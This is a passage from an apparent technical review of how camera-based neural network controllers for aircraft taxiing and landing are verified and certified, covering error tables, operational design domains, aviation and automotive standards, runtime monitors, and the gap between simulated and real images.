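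Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates, so a monitor can check it while the aircraft moves. In the nine-output model, this monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading the modelled aircraft can reach. In effect, it calculates the aircraft's position and heading from the known starting point and the commands so far. The model leaves out gusts and tyre slip, either of which would make that calculation wrong.

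The monitor kept the model safe by aborting whenever an estimate broke the rule. The probability of an abort approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. Such a system is safe only if stopping is safe, and airport operators would soon find the repeated stops unacceptable.

### Probabilities from a table of errors

Excluding every dangerous sequence of estimates does not account for how rarely some of them occur. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured errors. They ran Boeing's network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it confused one range of values with another. The table gives the results for heading.

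| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers position. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the tables, applies the controller's command and moves the aircraft. PRISM, a program for analysing such random processes, then adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in failure.

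An aircraft in the centre and pointing straight ahead has a 26.6% probability of getting a mistaken command to turn right. It then points right and lies to the right of the line, where the probability of another right turn is 3.7%. A second right turn exceeds the heading limit, so the probability of failing this way within the first two steps is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

The researchers then added a check that rejects images on which the network is probably wrong. It uses rules, mined from the network's internal values, that were associated with errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. The check passed 82.1% of the images, and 76% of the headings on these were correct, compared with 70% without the check. In the two-step calculation, the probabilities fall to 23.7% and 1.8%, so the risk drops from about 1% to 0.4%. Failure probabilities computed with PRISM for longer runs were also lower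 with the check.

If the check fails, the system takes another image and aborts after ten failures in a row. In the model, the probability of ten straight failures is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This assumes that the images are independent. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes one image to fail will probably affect the next nine too, so aborts could be far more common. The same assumption affects the failure probabilities, since the controller can often correct a single error but not a long run of errors in the same direction.

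The tables are estimates too. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could do so for only four steps within two hours. They also assume that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same.

### Separate tables for bright and dark

Pooling results from all conditions in a single table hides the differences between them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* split the taxiing images by light and found that the network got the heading right in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. The researchers built a separate model for each lighting condition and joined the models in sequence, with 20 steps in each condition. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and pointing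 straight ahead.

| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The combined figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark. Separate tables also capture darkness that lasts, whereas with a single table, darkness is drawn at random again at every step. But within each stretch, the estimates are still drawn independently.

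For a restricted set of starting distributions, the researchers proved a bound of 1 − (1 − 0.306)*ᵏ* on the probability of failure over *k* bright and dark stretches in an unknown order. The bound reaches 84% after five stretches, which is too weak to support approval of any aircraft. The researchers advise treating the high probabilities with caution because the models are so coarse. The comparison between bright and dark is more useful than any single figure.

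### Whether a more robust network makes a safer vehicle

Mangal and colleagues' argument that robustness improves safety depends on a correlation between robustness and accuracy. The check on the taxiing network did not test this argument directly, because it was not a check of robustness. The researchers explain that they could not use a standard robustness check, partly because the network outputs numbers instead of classes. Their result shows that rejecting probable errors makes the modelled aircraft safer, and any filter that finds such errors should have a similar effect.

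Cullen and colleagues point out that a robust network can give the same wrong answer throughout a pixel-norm ball. Conversely, in the worked example, the vehicle at the centreline stays within its limits even with a very fragile network, whose output swings between −10 m and 10 m after a tiny pixel change.

Robustness helps extend a contract beyond the sampled images. If an estimate lies at least 0.5 m inside the permitted range, and a verifier proves that it moves by at most 0.5 m within a pixel-norm ball, then every image in that ball taken from the same position also conforms. This is a better reason to prove robustness than its correlation with accuracy, and it ties the tolerance to the permitted range. A direct test of whether robustness makes the vehicle safer would compare how often the same vehicle fails with two equally accurate networks, one more robust than the other. Neither Mangal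 and colleagues nor the taxiing study ran such a test.

### Which errors matter and which images count

The main objection to all these methods is that they do not identify which images the guarantee covers. The weakest assumption is not defined in terms of images, and a contract or an error table covers only what its data contained. Mitra and colleagues accept that the resulting assurances hold only while the vehicle stays within a narrow set of operating conditions. A better controller model does not make the data match what the camera will record.

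The objection is correct, but methods that start from a set of images still need an output property, and they often take its tolerance from convention or from the network's typical error. A contract derives the tolerance from the safety of the whole vehicle. In the worked example, a verifier would have to prove only that the estimate is within 23 m at the centreline, which leaves more time for the hard queries near the edge.

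Knowing which network errors could make the vehicle unsafe also narrows the search for images that cause them. Mitra and colleagues describe how Dreossi and colleagues first replaced the network with a simple approximation and computed the situations in which a wrong output could turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one. They then searched for misleading images only in those situations. This worked for driving systems whose networks had hundreds of millions of parameters, but such a search can only find failures and cannot prove that there are none.

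A derived requirement is valid only for the system it was derived from. If the controller in the worked example removed half of the reported error at each step instead of a fifth, the uniform tolerance would rise from 3 m to 4.2 m, but the tolerance at the centreline would fall from 23 m to 9.2 m. A network with a 10 m error at the centreline would pass with the old controller but fail with the new one. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the contract and retest the network against it after any change to the controller, even if the network is unchanged.

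## Operating conditions declared in advance, and what standards require

Aircraft manuals limit when a crew may use certain equipment. An automatic landing system, for example, has a maximum crosswind, which pilots can obey without knowing how it was derived. An operational design domain (ODD) sets similar limits for a camera-steered vehicle, and the specification covers the images the camera could record within those limits.

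Declaring the operational design domain (ODD) in advance lets other people check the choice of perturbations. A regulator can compare a visibility limit with an airport's weather records, and an airline can judge whether a system restricted to clear daylight is worth buying, but a pixel radius of 0.05 is of little use to either. Engineers can also leave out conditions the vehicle will never meet in service, such as snow at a tropical airport. Li and colleagues' landing contracts produced a set of safe conditions at the end of the analysis, whereas an ODD is declared before training and testing, so anyone can see if the developer later narrows it to get a better result.

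### From a declaration to parameters

For landing, the declaration usually starts with geometry. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) defines a *generic landing approach cone* by ranges for six parameters, which fix the aircraft's position and orientation. *LARD 2.0* uses these ranges:

- The aircraft is between 6,000 m and 280 m from the landing threshold, the line at the start of the runway.
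- Its sideways offset is at most 3 degrees to either side, seen from the threshold.
- Its glide angle is between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, measured from a point on the centreline 305 m past the threshold.
- Its pitch is between 15 degrees nose-down and 5 degrees nose-up.
- The limits on yaw and roll depend on the distance. Over the last 2,500 m they are 18.5 and 10 degrees to either side.

Because the limits are angles, the permitted range of positions also varies with distance. At 6,000 m, the aircraft may be up to 314 m to the side and between 198 and 574 m high. At 280 m, it may be only 15 m to the side and between 18 and 53 m high. Separate limits in metres would produce a box that includes an aircraft 280 m from the threshold and 574 m up, which would have to descend at about 45 degrees. About three quarters of that box lies outside the cone, so a verifier would spend most of its time on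 unrealistic landings.

An ODD is therefore a set D of permitted *combinations* of vehicle state *s* and surroundings *e*, and the earlier input set becomes

X = {R(*s*, *e*): (*s*, *e*) ∈ D},

where R is the camera model. Weather needs the same care, because separate ranges for rain and cloud would permit heavy rain from a clear sky.

Environmental conditions are harder to list than geometric ones. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* includes visibility, precipitation, sensor noise, wind, temperature, and the slope and roughness of the runway. Some of these barely affect the image. Wind matters mainly because it moves the aircraft, so it belongs in the equations of motion.

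A developer can also exclude difficult conditions from the ODD. The ODD in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) requires a fully visible runway, clear daylight and no adverse weather such as fog. This is a reasonable start, but "clear daylight" must be defined numerically before a verifier can use it.

### From parameters to images

The table takes the cone from *LARD 2.0* and adds invented limits for the other conditions.

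| Condition | Declared range | What changes in the image | Usable by a verifier today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, glide angle, offset | The approach cone | The runway's size, place and shape | In very small steps, or for simple drawn scenes |
| Visibility | 5 to 10 km | Contrast, which fades with distance | Yes, over flat ground |
| Lens dirt | One speck of up to 10 × 10 pixels | The pixels under the speck | Yes, one position at a time |
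| Time of day | 8:00 to 18:00 | Sun, shadows, glare and colour | Only as an overall change in brightness |

The first row has an exact formula, the homography of a flat runway, but the proofs so far cover only very short movements, such as the 10 cm in the runway study described earlier. At that step length, covering the cone's 5,720 m along a single line of approach would take 57,200 photographs, even if every proof succeeded. The steps could be much longer far from the runway, where a 10 cm movement is invisible.

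Visibility translates well. Meteorologists define it roughly as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so the share of light that gets through from a distance *d* is

*τ* = 0.05^(*d*/V),

where V is the visibility. With V between 5 and 10 km, *τ* lies between 0.55 and 0.74 for a runway threshold 1 km away, and between 0.09 and 0.30 for the far end at 4 km. The haze formula discussed earlier then gives each pixel as a function of V alone, and the usual straight-line bounds apply. The declared limit has become an input set, provided that the haze is even and someone knows its brightness.

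A speck of dirt of limited size can still appear anywhere in the image, and a 10 × 10 speck fits into a 112 × 112 image in 10,609 positions. The query for each position is easy to write, since the 100 pixels under the speck may take any value between the clean picture and the colour of the dirt. At one minute per query, checking every position in a single photograph would take about a week.

Time of day is a poor parameter because it does not determine the light. At 18:00 in Paris, the sun is still high in June, but in December it is already dark. The sun's elevation and its direction relative to the runway would be better parameters. A renderer can draw the resulting shadows and glare, but no simple formula relates the sun's position to the pixel values, so the network's behaviour under these conditions can be tested but not yet proved in a realistic scene.

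### Scenic and VerifAI on the taxiing network

Conditions without a usable formula can still be simulated. Scenic is a programming language for describing which scenes to simulate and how often. Each line gives an object or a condition a probability distribution, and one value can depend on another. For the landing cone, a program could draw the distance first and then a yaw angle from the range permitted at that distance. It could also draw the cloud cover and allow rain only if there are clouds. The software discards any scene that violates the program's stated requirements, such as a clear view of the runway. Each run produces one concrete scene.

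The program thus contains more than an ODD, which only separates permitted from forbidden conditions. It also sets how often each permitted condition is sampled, and this affects the measured failure rate. If a program draws the distance evenly from the whole cone, only 4% of its scenes come from the last 220 m, where errors probably matter most. A network that fails only there would have a low failure rate, but another program for the same ODD could sample that stretch more often and make the rate several times higher.

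Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used Scenic with VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing systems that contain learned components, on Boeing's experimental taxiing system. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, they worked in three stages:

1. *Falsification*: VerifAI searched for conditions in which the simulated aircraft violated its requirement. It found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline and others in which it left the runway altogether.
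2. *Diagnosis*: the researchers sorted the failures into distinct cases and ran special tests to confirm the cause of each.
3. *Retraining*: they used what they had learned to retrain the network. This removed several of the failure cases and improved the taxiing overall.

A search can use the size of each error as a guide. If the requirement is to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, it is better to look for failures near a run that strays by 1.4 m than near one that strays by 0.2 m. This matters when a failure requires several conditions at once. For example, if the network fails only when the sun's height, the heading and the position along the runway each fall in one particular tenth of their range, only one scene in a thousand will reveal the failure, and a thousand random scenes would have a 37% chance of missing it. Guidance helps only if the errors grow gradually as the conditions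 approach the failure.

The second stage is the main advantage over a search for bad pixels. Each failure found this way comes with a time, a place and a weather setting, so engineers can vary one of these and see whether the failure disappears. They can then collect more images of that kind or exclude the condition from the ODD. Retraining removed several failure cases, but VerifAI did not prove that none remain.

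### What the European regulator requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. On 10 November 2025 it published a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, which builds on that issue. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, the agency had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal for individual areas of aviation. A third issue of the concept paper, which extends it to advanced automation, was open for comment until August.

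EASA's guidance centers on *learning assurance*, the systematic work of showing that a trained network meets its requirements, performs well on new data and is robust. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that robustness here includes meeting performance targets in all foreseeable conditions, resisting small perturbations and behaving acceptably in adverse situations. The applicant must define the performance measures and test the network on independent data that reflect its operation.

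The applicant also defines the limits of the conditions in which the system will operate. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) expects evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities begin discussions with applicants by asking about the boundaries of that domain and what the system should not be used for. The paper does not list perturbations that every camera must withstand. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA requires an operational design domain (ODD) but gives no further guidance on how to define one. They propose a tabular language for defining it.

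Some freedom is unavoidable because a maintenance tool and a landing camera face different conditions. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes this point about the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but leaves the technical detail to standards. Someone has to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under which perturbations. Without a common standard, two developers of the same landing system could choose different requirements, and the one with the easier requirements would get the better result.

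### Stability of the output or of the performance

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, is closest to the verification query. ISO/IEC (2023) defines a *domain* as a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment, which is nearly an ODD. The attributes must be clearly defined, and a robustness specification should put bounds on them. In one example, a network must give a photograph of a car the same label when the photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees. That figure is only an illustration, and a developer must find the right one for a particular camera.

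The standard defines *stability* as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), from a research project for EASA, instead applies the word to a network's *performance* on noisy or corrupted data. A correct position estimate has to change when the aircraft moves, so a network used for taxiing can have stable performance even though its output changes.

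ISO/IEC partly solve this with a companion property, *sensitivity*, which is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. A developer could therefore require stability under haze and sensitivity to position. However, the note explaining the term describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when an input change is informative, which looks like a mistake for "more".

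"Robustness" also has no single meaning. According to the MLEAP Consortium, EASA's guidance uses the term to cover rare and extreme cases, images unlike the training data and deliberate attacks, while the term can have a different meaning in the ISO/IEC standards. The consortium distinguishes pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario perturbations, and suggests linking these levels to the ODD. For a landing camera, they might range from sensor noise to a worn runway marking or fog that thickens during the approach. A proof for a pixel-norm ball would be evidence only about pixel-level perturbations.

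### How far the official trials have gone

EASA regards formal methods as useful evidence. In a project with the aerospace company Collins, summarised in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, researchers applied them to a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. They showed how proofs and supporting statistics could help to check data quality, the network's stability and robustness, and whether the network behaves as intended.

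Ground crews use the network's estimates to plan maintenance, however, so it had no part in steering. EASA concluded that the tools need to scale better and named networks with many inputs as a subject for further research. The project is good evidence that a regulator can accept this kind of argument in principle, but little evidence that the same would hold for networks that process camera images.

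The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working from individual applications towards general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins agreed on a method of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins wrote the ODD and submitted it with the training process and test results. The FAA and Collins chose a case in which an error would do little harm.

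Aviation grades such functions by *design assurance level* (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The altitude network is level D. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, consider a hypothetical level A system. It uses three cameras to estimate an aircraft's sideways distance and heading relative to the centreline after touchdown, which is almost the same task as TaxiNet's.

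An FAA-sponsored study builds its safety case on three *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit. *Intent* means that the stated requirements capture what people actually need. *Correctness* means that the system meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions, and *innocuity* means that anything else it does is harmless. The foreseeable operating conditions amount to an operational design domain (ODD), which the developer again has to supply. The FAA has not adopted the study as policy.

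### The unfinished aviation standard

ED-324, also called ARP6983, is the document most likely to settle these questions for industry. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, are writing it through a joint committee formed in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first American ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December, and listed a target of June 2027 for the companion document on use cases.

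The first issue of the standard will not apply to most of the networks described here. The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also refuse levels A and B at first. The runway system that Paul and colleagues studied, which they assumed to be level A, would therefore be excluded by both the draft and EASA. A camera system used only to advise the pilot might qualify, and it could provide operating experience before anyone proposes a more critical use.

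### Standards for cars

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as a camera mistaking a reflection for a lane marking. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safer and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The search allows for hazards missing from the developer's list, but the developer still has to justify when to stop searching.

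ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI. According to exida, its chapters include deriving safety requirements, verification and measures during operation. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* says that the standard describes properties that can support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. An engineer can therefore use it to structure a safety argument, but will need another source for a range of yaw angles.

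### Conditions that nobody listed

An ODD can contain only the conditions that someone thought of. Checklists such as CV-HAZOP make the list longer but cannot show that it is complete. For example, if a developer declares limits only on light, haze and position, all three may be within their limits when low sun reflects off a wet runway. The landing then counts as inside the ODD, although the proof covers no images with such reflections.

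The usual reply is that the system can monitor its conditions in operation and, when they are no longer suitable, hand over to the pilot or break off the approach. How well this works depends on what the monitor measures.

Any proof applies only within the ODD, which a monitor can enforce by comparing instrument readings with the declared limits. The objection still stands, because the monitor cannot check a condition that nobody declared. Even declared conditions can be hard to check. The approach cone is defined by the aircraft's position, which is what the camera system is supposed to estimate. GPS could supply the position independently, but not when the camera is used in place of GPS. Similarly, a monitor must find the runway before it can confirm that the runway is fully visible.

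Other monitors examine the image and reject it if it differs too much from the development data. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) state in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, that performance guarantees require the inputs to fit the intended distribution. Such a monitor might well reject the mirror-like runway even if nobody had listed it, so it does answer the objection, but only statistically.

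Suppose an unlisted condition affects one landing in a thousand, and the monitor catches 90% of these landings but also rejects 1% of normal ones. In a million landings, it correctly rejects 900 and wrongly rejects 9,990, so about eleven in twelve rejections are wrong. Another 100 landings continue in conditions that no proof covers, though the network may cope with many of them. The 90% figure is also hard to establish, because engineers can measure it only on unusual conditions they have already imagined.

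Some dangerous images look ordinary. A taxiway beside the runway can look very much like a runway, and pilots have occasionally landed on taxiways by mistake. A monitor that measures only how familiar an image looks would be unlikely to flag the taxiway image.

The reply also depends on the vehicle having somewhere safe to go. At 70 m/s, an airliner covers the approach cone in 82 seconds and reaches the threshold 4 seconds after leaving it. The aircraft has plenty of time to climb away if the monitor detects fog at 3 km, but very little if the monitor first reacts to glare at 280 m. The specification therefore has to state which conditions the monitor must detect and how quickly it must respond at each distance.

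Monitoring is more convincing as a way to improve the list over time. If the aircraft records every rejected image, engineers can find out what caused the rejection, then either add that condition to the ODD or explicitly exclude it. Adding a condition enlarges the input set, so they must repeat the affected tests and proofs before the system may operate under that condition.

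## Whether the verified images include those the camera will record

If the camera records an image outside the verified set, the network may still steer correctly, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this as an implication: if a model has a proven property, and the assumptions linking the model to the real system hold, then the real system has the property too. One such assumption is that data in service follow the same distribution as the data used to build the model. They reviewed 104 papers on the control, verification and monitoring of physical systems and extracted 423 assumptions. Only 8.5% of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for modelling. They acknowledge that page limits may explain some of the omissions, but a proof about a camera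 system depends heavily on assumptions about sensing and perception, which these papers stated least often.

Two numbers describe how well an input set fits a camera: its *coverage*, which is the share of real images it contains, and the share of the set that no camera could record. Coverage is easy to maximise by including every possible image, but no useful network could meet its requirement on all of them.

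| Input set | Evidence that real images fall inside | Impossible images inside |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-norm balls | On handwritten digits, new images fell outside | Many, since every pixel varies separately |
| Physical changes to a photograph | An exact formula, for flat scenes and listed changes | Few, apart from invented edges and the verifier's slack |
| Drawn scenes | Mostly comparison of the drawing with the site | Few for exact images, many for interval images |
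| Image generators | The recall metric, on simulator images only | Some visibly flawed pictures, which nobody has counted |
| Limits of human eyesight | None, since the limits describe viewers and not cameras | Any change that people tolerate but the camera never produces |
| Contracts and error tables | The share of recorded estimates that conform | Not applicable, since they contain estimates instead of images |
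| Declared operating conditions | Weather and flight records, for the declared conditions only | Depends on the camera model |

Little of this evidence comes from photographs taken by a real vehicle's camera.

### Patterns of active neurons

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) checked whether pixel-norm balls around training images of handwritten digits would contain the test images, and they report coverage of 0%. For one test image of a 1, the nearest training image was 0.53 away under the maximum norm. Changing that training image by 0.2 fooled the network, so any ball that a verifier could prove around it is too small to reach the test image. Even the two most similar images of any digit differed by well over 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Balls around runway photographs would probably also miss the images recorded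 after the camera turns even slightly.

Their alternative defines the input set by which of the network's ReLUs are on or off. To find the pattern for a digit, the method runs the network on all training images of that digit and lists the ReLUs that are on for at least a share δ of them, and those that are off for at least that share. An image follows the pattern if every listed ReLU is in its listed state, however much its pixels differ from those of the training images. The verifier must then prove that the network gives every such image the right label.

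The table adds up their counts for the 10,000 test images.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

Coverage falls quickly because an image has to match every listed ReLU. At δ = 0.99, each ReLU may differ from its listed state on up to 1% of the training images, and these mismatches add up across hundreds of them.

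For the digit 1, the verifier proved that no image following the δ = 0.99 pattern can get another label. This pattern covers 84% of the test 1s. The δ = 1 pattern covers 99% of them, but the property is false for it, because the verifier found counterexamples within 0.2 of a single training image. The digit 1 is a favourable case, since its images resemble each other most. For the digit 8, the δ = 0.99 pattern covers only 71%. On small colour photographs, no pattern existed at δ = 1, and Geng and colleagues give no coverage figures for these.

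The main worry is that the requirement depends partly on the network being verified. Consider a network that ignores its input and always outputs "1". Its ReLUs are in the same state for every image, so its pattern for 1 covers every test 1 and the proof succeeds. The fault shows up only when someone counts the test images of other digits that follow the same pattern, which in this case is all 8,865 of them. Geng and colleagues made such counts and also proved that no image can follow two digits' patterns at δ = 0.99, a check that the constant network would fail.

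These checks rule out a useless network, but the proof still shows only which label the network gives, not whether that label is correct. If the early layers turn a picture of a 7 into the pattern for 1, the proof guarantees the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues' bend classifier has a similar weakness. For a steering network, an engineer would have to divide the positions into ranges, find a pattern for each range from photographs with measured positions, and count how many new photographs match the pattern for the wrong range.

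### Simulated and real images compared

When the input set comes from a simulator, a poor match with reality can cause tests to miss real failures or find failures that occur only in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these errors *false confidence* and *false alarms*. Of the 235 driving studies they reviewed, 76% try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 studies report more than one family of measures, such as image similarity together with driving behaviour, so it is often unclear whether more realistic images make the test results more accurate.

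An experiment with a small car produced both kinds of error in the same camera network. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a simulated copy of the car and its indoor tracks, using photographs of the real floors as textures. They then replaced parts of the simulation with real ones. The table shows how many runs failed.

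| Images | Car | Track with obstacles at a bend | Unfamiliar room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Simulated | Real | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Real, with drawn obstacles | Real | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Real | Real | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

On the first track, switching to the real car made no difference, while switching to real images removed every failure. The simulated images therefore caused the false alarms. In the unfamiliar room, a failure that occurred in every real run did not appear in simulation. Three to five runs per case are too few to give reliable failure rates, but the differences between cases are large. The results also favour input sets made by changing only a few things in real photographs.

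In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained runway detectors for landing on real images, on images from the flight simulator X-Plane 12, or on both. They tested every detector on real photographs from eight airports that were not in any training set. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the predicted boxes closely match the true ones.

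| Training images | Real photographs by day | Real photographs at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The simulated images evidently share many of the features that a detector needs. The near tie by day does not show that they are equivalent to real images, because the simulated set was ten times larger and showed 199 airports instead of 19. The night scores are more relevant to coverage. Leaving out a single condition cut the score by three quarters, so behaviour on daytime images can be a very poor guide to behaviour at night. But a detection score does not measure how many real night images fall inside a verified set.

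Simulators also differ from one another. *LARD 2.0* rendered the same approaches with five programs and found that a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on those but poorly on images from the other four. Katz and colleagues' taxiing generator may have the same weakness, since it also learned only from X-Plane. But the *LARD 2.0* experiment included no real photographs, and Chigot and colleagues' detector did transfer from X-Plane images to real photographs, so the weakness may depend on how the training images were made.

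### Noise learned from real data

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) start with a clean model of the sensor and learn from recordings how real readings differ from it. Their real data come from a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Shiny surfaces deflect some beams, so the walls appear to have gaps. A classifier uses the car's position and the clean scan to predict which of 21 beams will be lost, and the model sets those beams to the maximum distance.

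The researchers had only 115 recorded drives, so they used all of them for training and kept none for testing. They judged the noise model by its effect on driving, because a small difference between two scans can matter much more than a large one. The steering commands for real and modelled scans were close on average but sometimes differed by the full 30-degree range. The table compares the share of safe runs for four controllers.

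| Controller | Real car | Medium noise model | Largest noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% | 97% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% | 91% |
| 4 | 0% | 29% | 27% |

The largest model reproduced the lost beams in 100% of the training scans, and the medium one in 87%. Yet the largest was slightly worse overall at predicting safe runs, possibly because it had memorised the recordings. Both models also overstated the safety of controller 4, which crashed in every real run.

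Waite and colleagues then proved that controller 2, with a second network to filter out the noise, takes a right-hand turn safely under the medium noise model. But the model produces only one set of lost beams for each exact position. If the reflections vary between two passes through the same spot, the proof does not cover at least one of the real scans. Their camera example uses artificially blurred pictures from a simple computer game, so it provides no evidence about real photographs.

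### Testing an old model in a new environment

A model that fits one airport may not fit another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely an existing model is to hold in a new environment. It compares the network's errors instead of the images, which avoids having to measure distances between images.

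Their model resembles the error tables for the taxiing network, but stores a range for each probability. Suppose the network gave a wrong estimate for 20 of 200 images taken from one cell, a small range of positions. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is then 6.2% to 15.0%. A program assumes the worst rates within such intervals and calculates the lowest probability that the vehicle stays safe.

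In the new environment, the engineer collects fresh images with known positions. If all error rates *p* were equally likely beforehand, then after *k* errors in *n* images the probability density of *p* is proportional to

*pᵏ*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ⁻ᵏ*.

The share of the area under this curve that lies between 6.2% and 15.0% is the confidence that the old interval still holds.

| New images | Errors | Confidence in the old interval |
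|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 76% |
| 100 | 30 | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 36% |

The last row has the old error rate of 10%, but ten images are too few to confirm it. Low confidence can therefore mean that the environment has changed or that the engineer has too little data. When there are more than two possible estimates, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the curve, and the program finds the confidence by random sampling.

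Peper and colleagues summarise all the cells by their median confidence, because cells with little data would make the minimum uselessly low. Their theorem, however, applies to the minimum. With the median, almost half of the cells could have zero confidence, and these might be the ones at the runway's edge, where errors matter most.

They tried the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a point whose location it can only estimate. The confidence was between 65% and 78% in four sets of data from the unchanged environment, and zero in all ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates. The two groups were perfectly separated, but they were easy to tell apart because the added error had cut the agent's success rate from 100% to between 2.5% and 51%. The researchers left out smaller shifts, for which an engineer would most need the test, because they could not tell whether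 the old model still applied.

The researchers also measured how much impossible behaviour the model allowed. The model included all the real behaviour they observed, but only about a fifth of the movements it allowed were real. Partly for this reason, the proof guaranteed a success rate of only 58% for an agent that succeeded in every test run. The second case, a car climbing a hill, did use pictures, with artificial noise. The proof gave at least a 99.9% chance of reaching the goal, but from starting points where the car was already heading for it at or near top speed.

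### A coverage test on held-out photographs

To find out whether Katz and colleagues' taxiing proof applies to a real aircraft, an engineer needs new photographs taken from surveyed positions. One test is to apply the recall metric to these photographs, but the result measures coverage only if the proof includes all images within the metric's distance limit.

A simpler test compares steering commands. The proof already contains the smallest and largest steering angle for each of its 16,384 cells of position and heading. If the network's command for a real photograph lies within the range for the photograph's cell, the proof covers the aircraft's next movement, even if the generator could not have produced that image. This is enough for the closed-loop result, as long as the equations of motion are right. The engineer has to repeat the test whenever the network changes.

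Suppose the engineer picks one photograph at random from each of 300 taxi runs on different days, and all 300 commands are in range. The share *q* of photographs that would fail is then at most 1.0% with 95% confidence, because

(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives *q* = 0.01. With three failures, the limit rises to 2.6%. Even 1% is a lot for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, since it amounts to one uncovered image about every three seconds.

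If all 300 photographs came from ten seconds of video, they would be much weaker evidence, because they would share the same light, runway and dirt on the lens. Independent real images are scarce. The dataset *LARD* (2023) included only 103 images from real landings, because labelling them by hand took so long. Even if all 103 came from separate landings and passed, the limit would be 2.9%.

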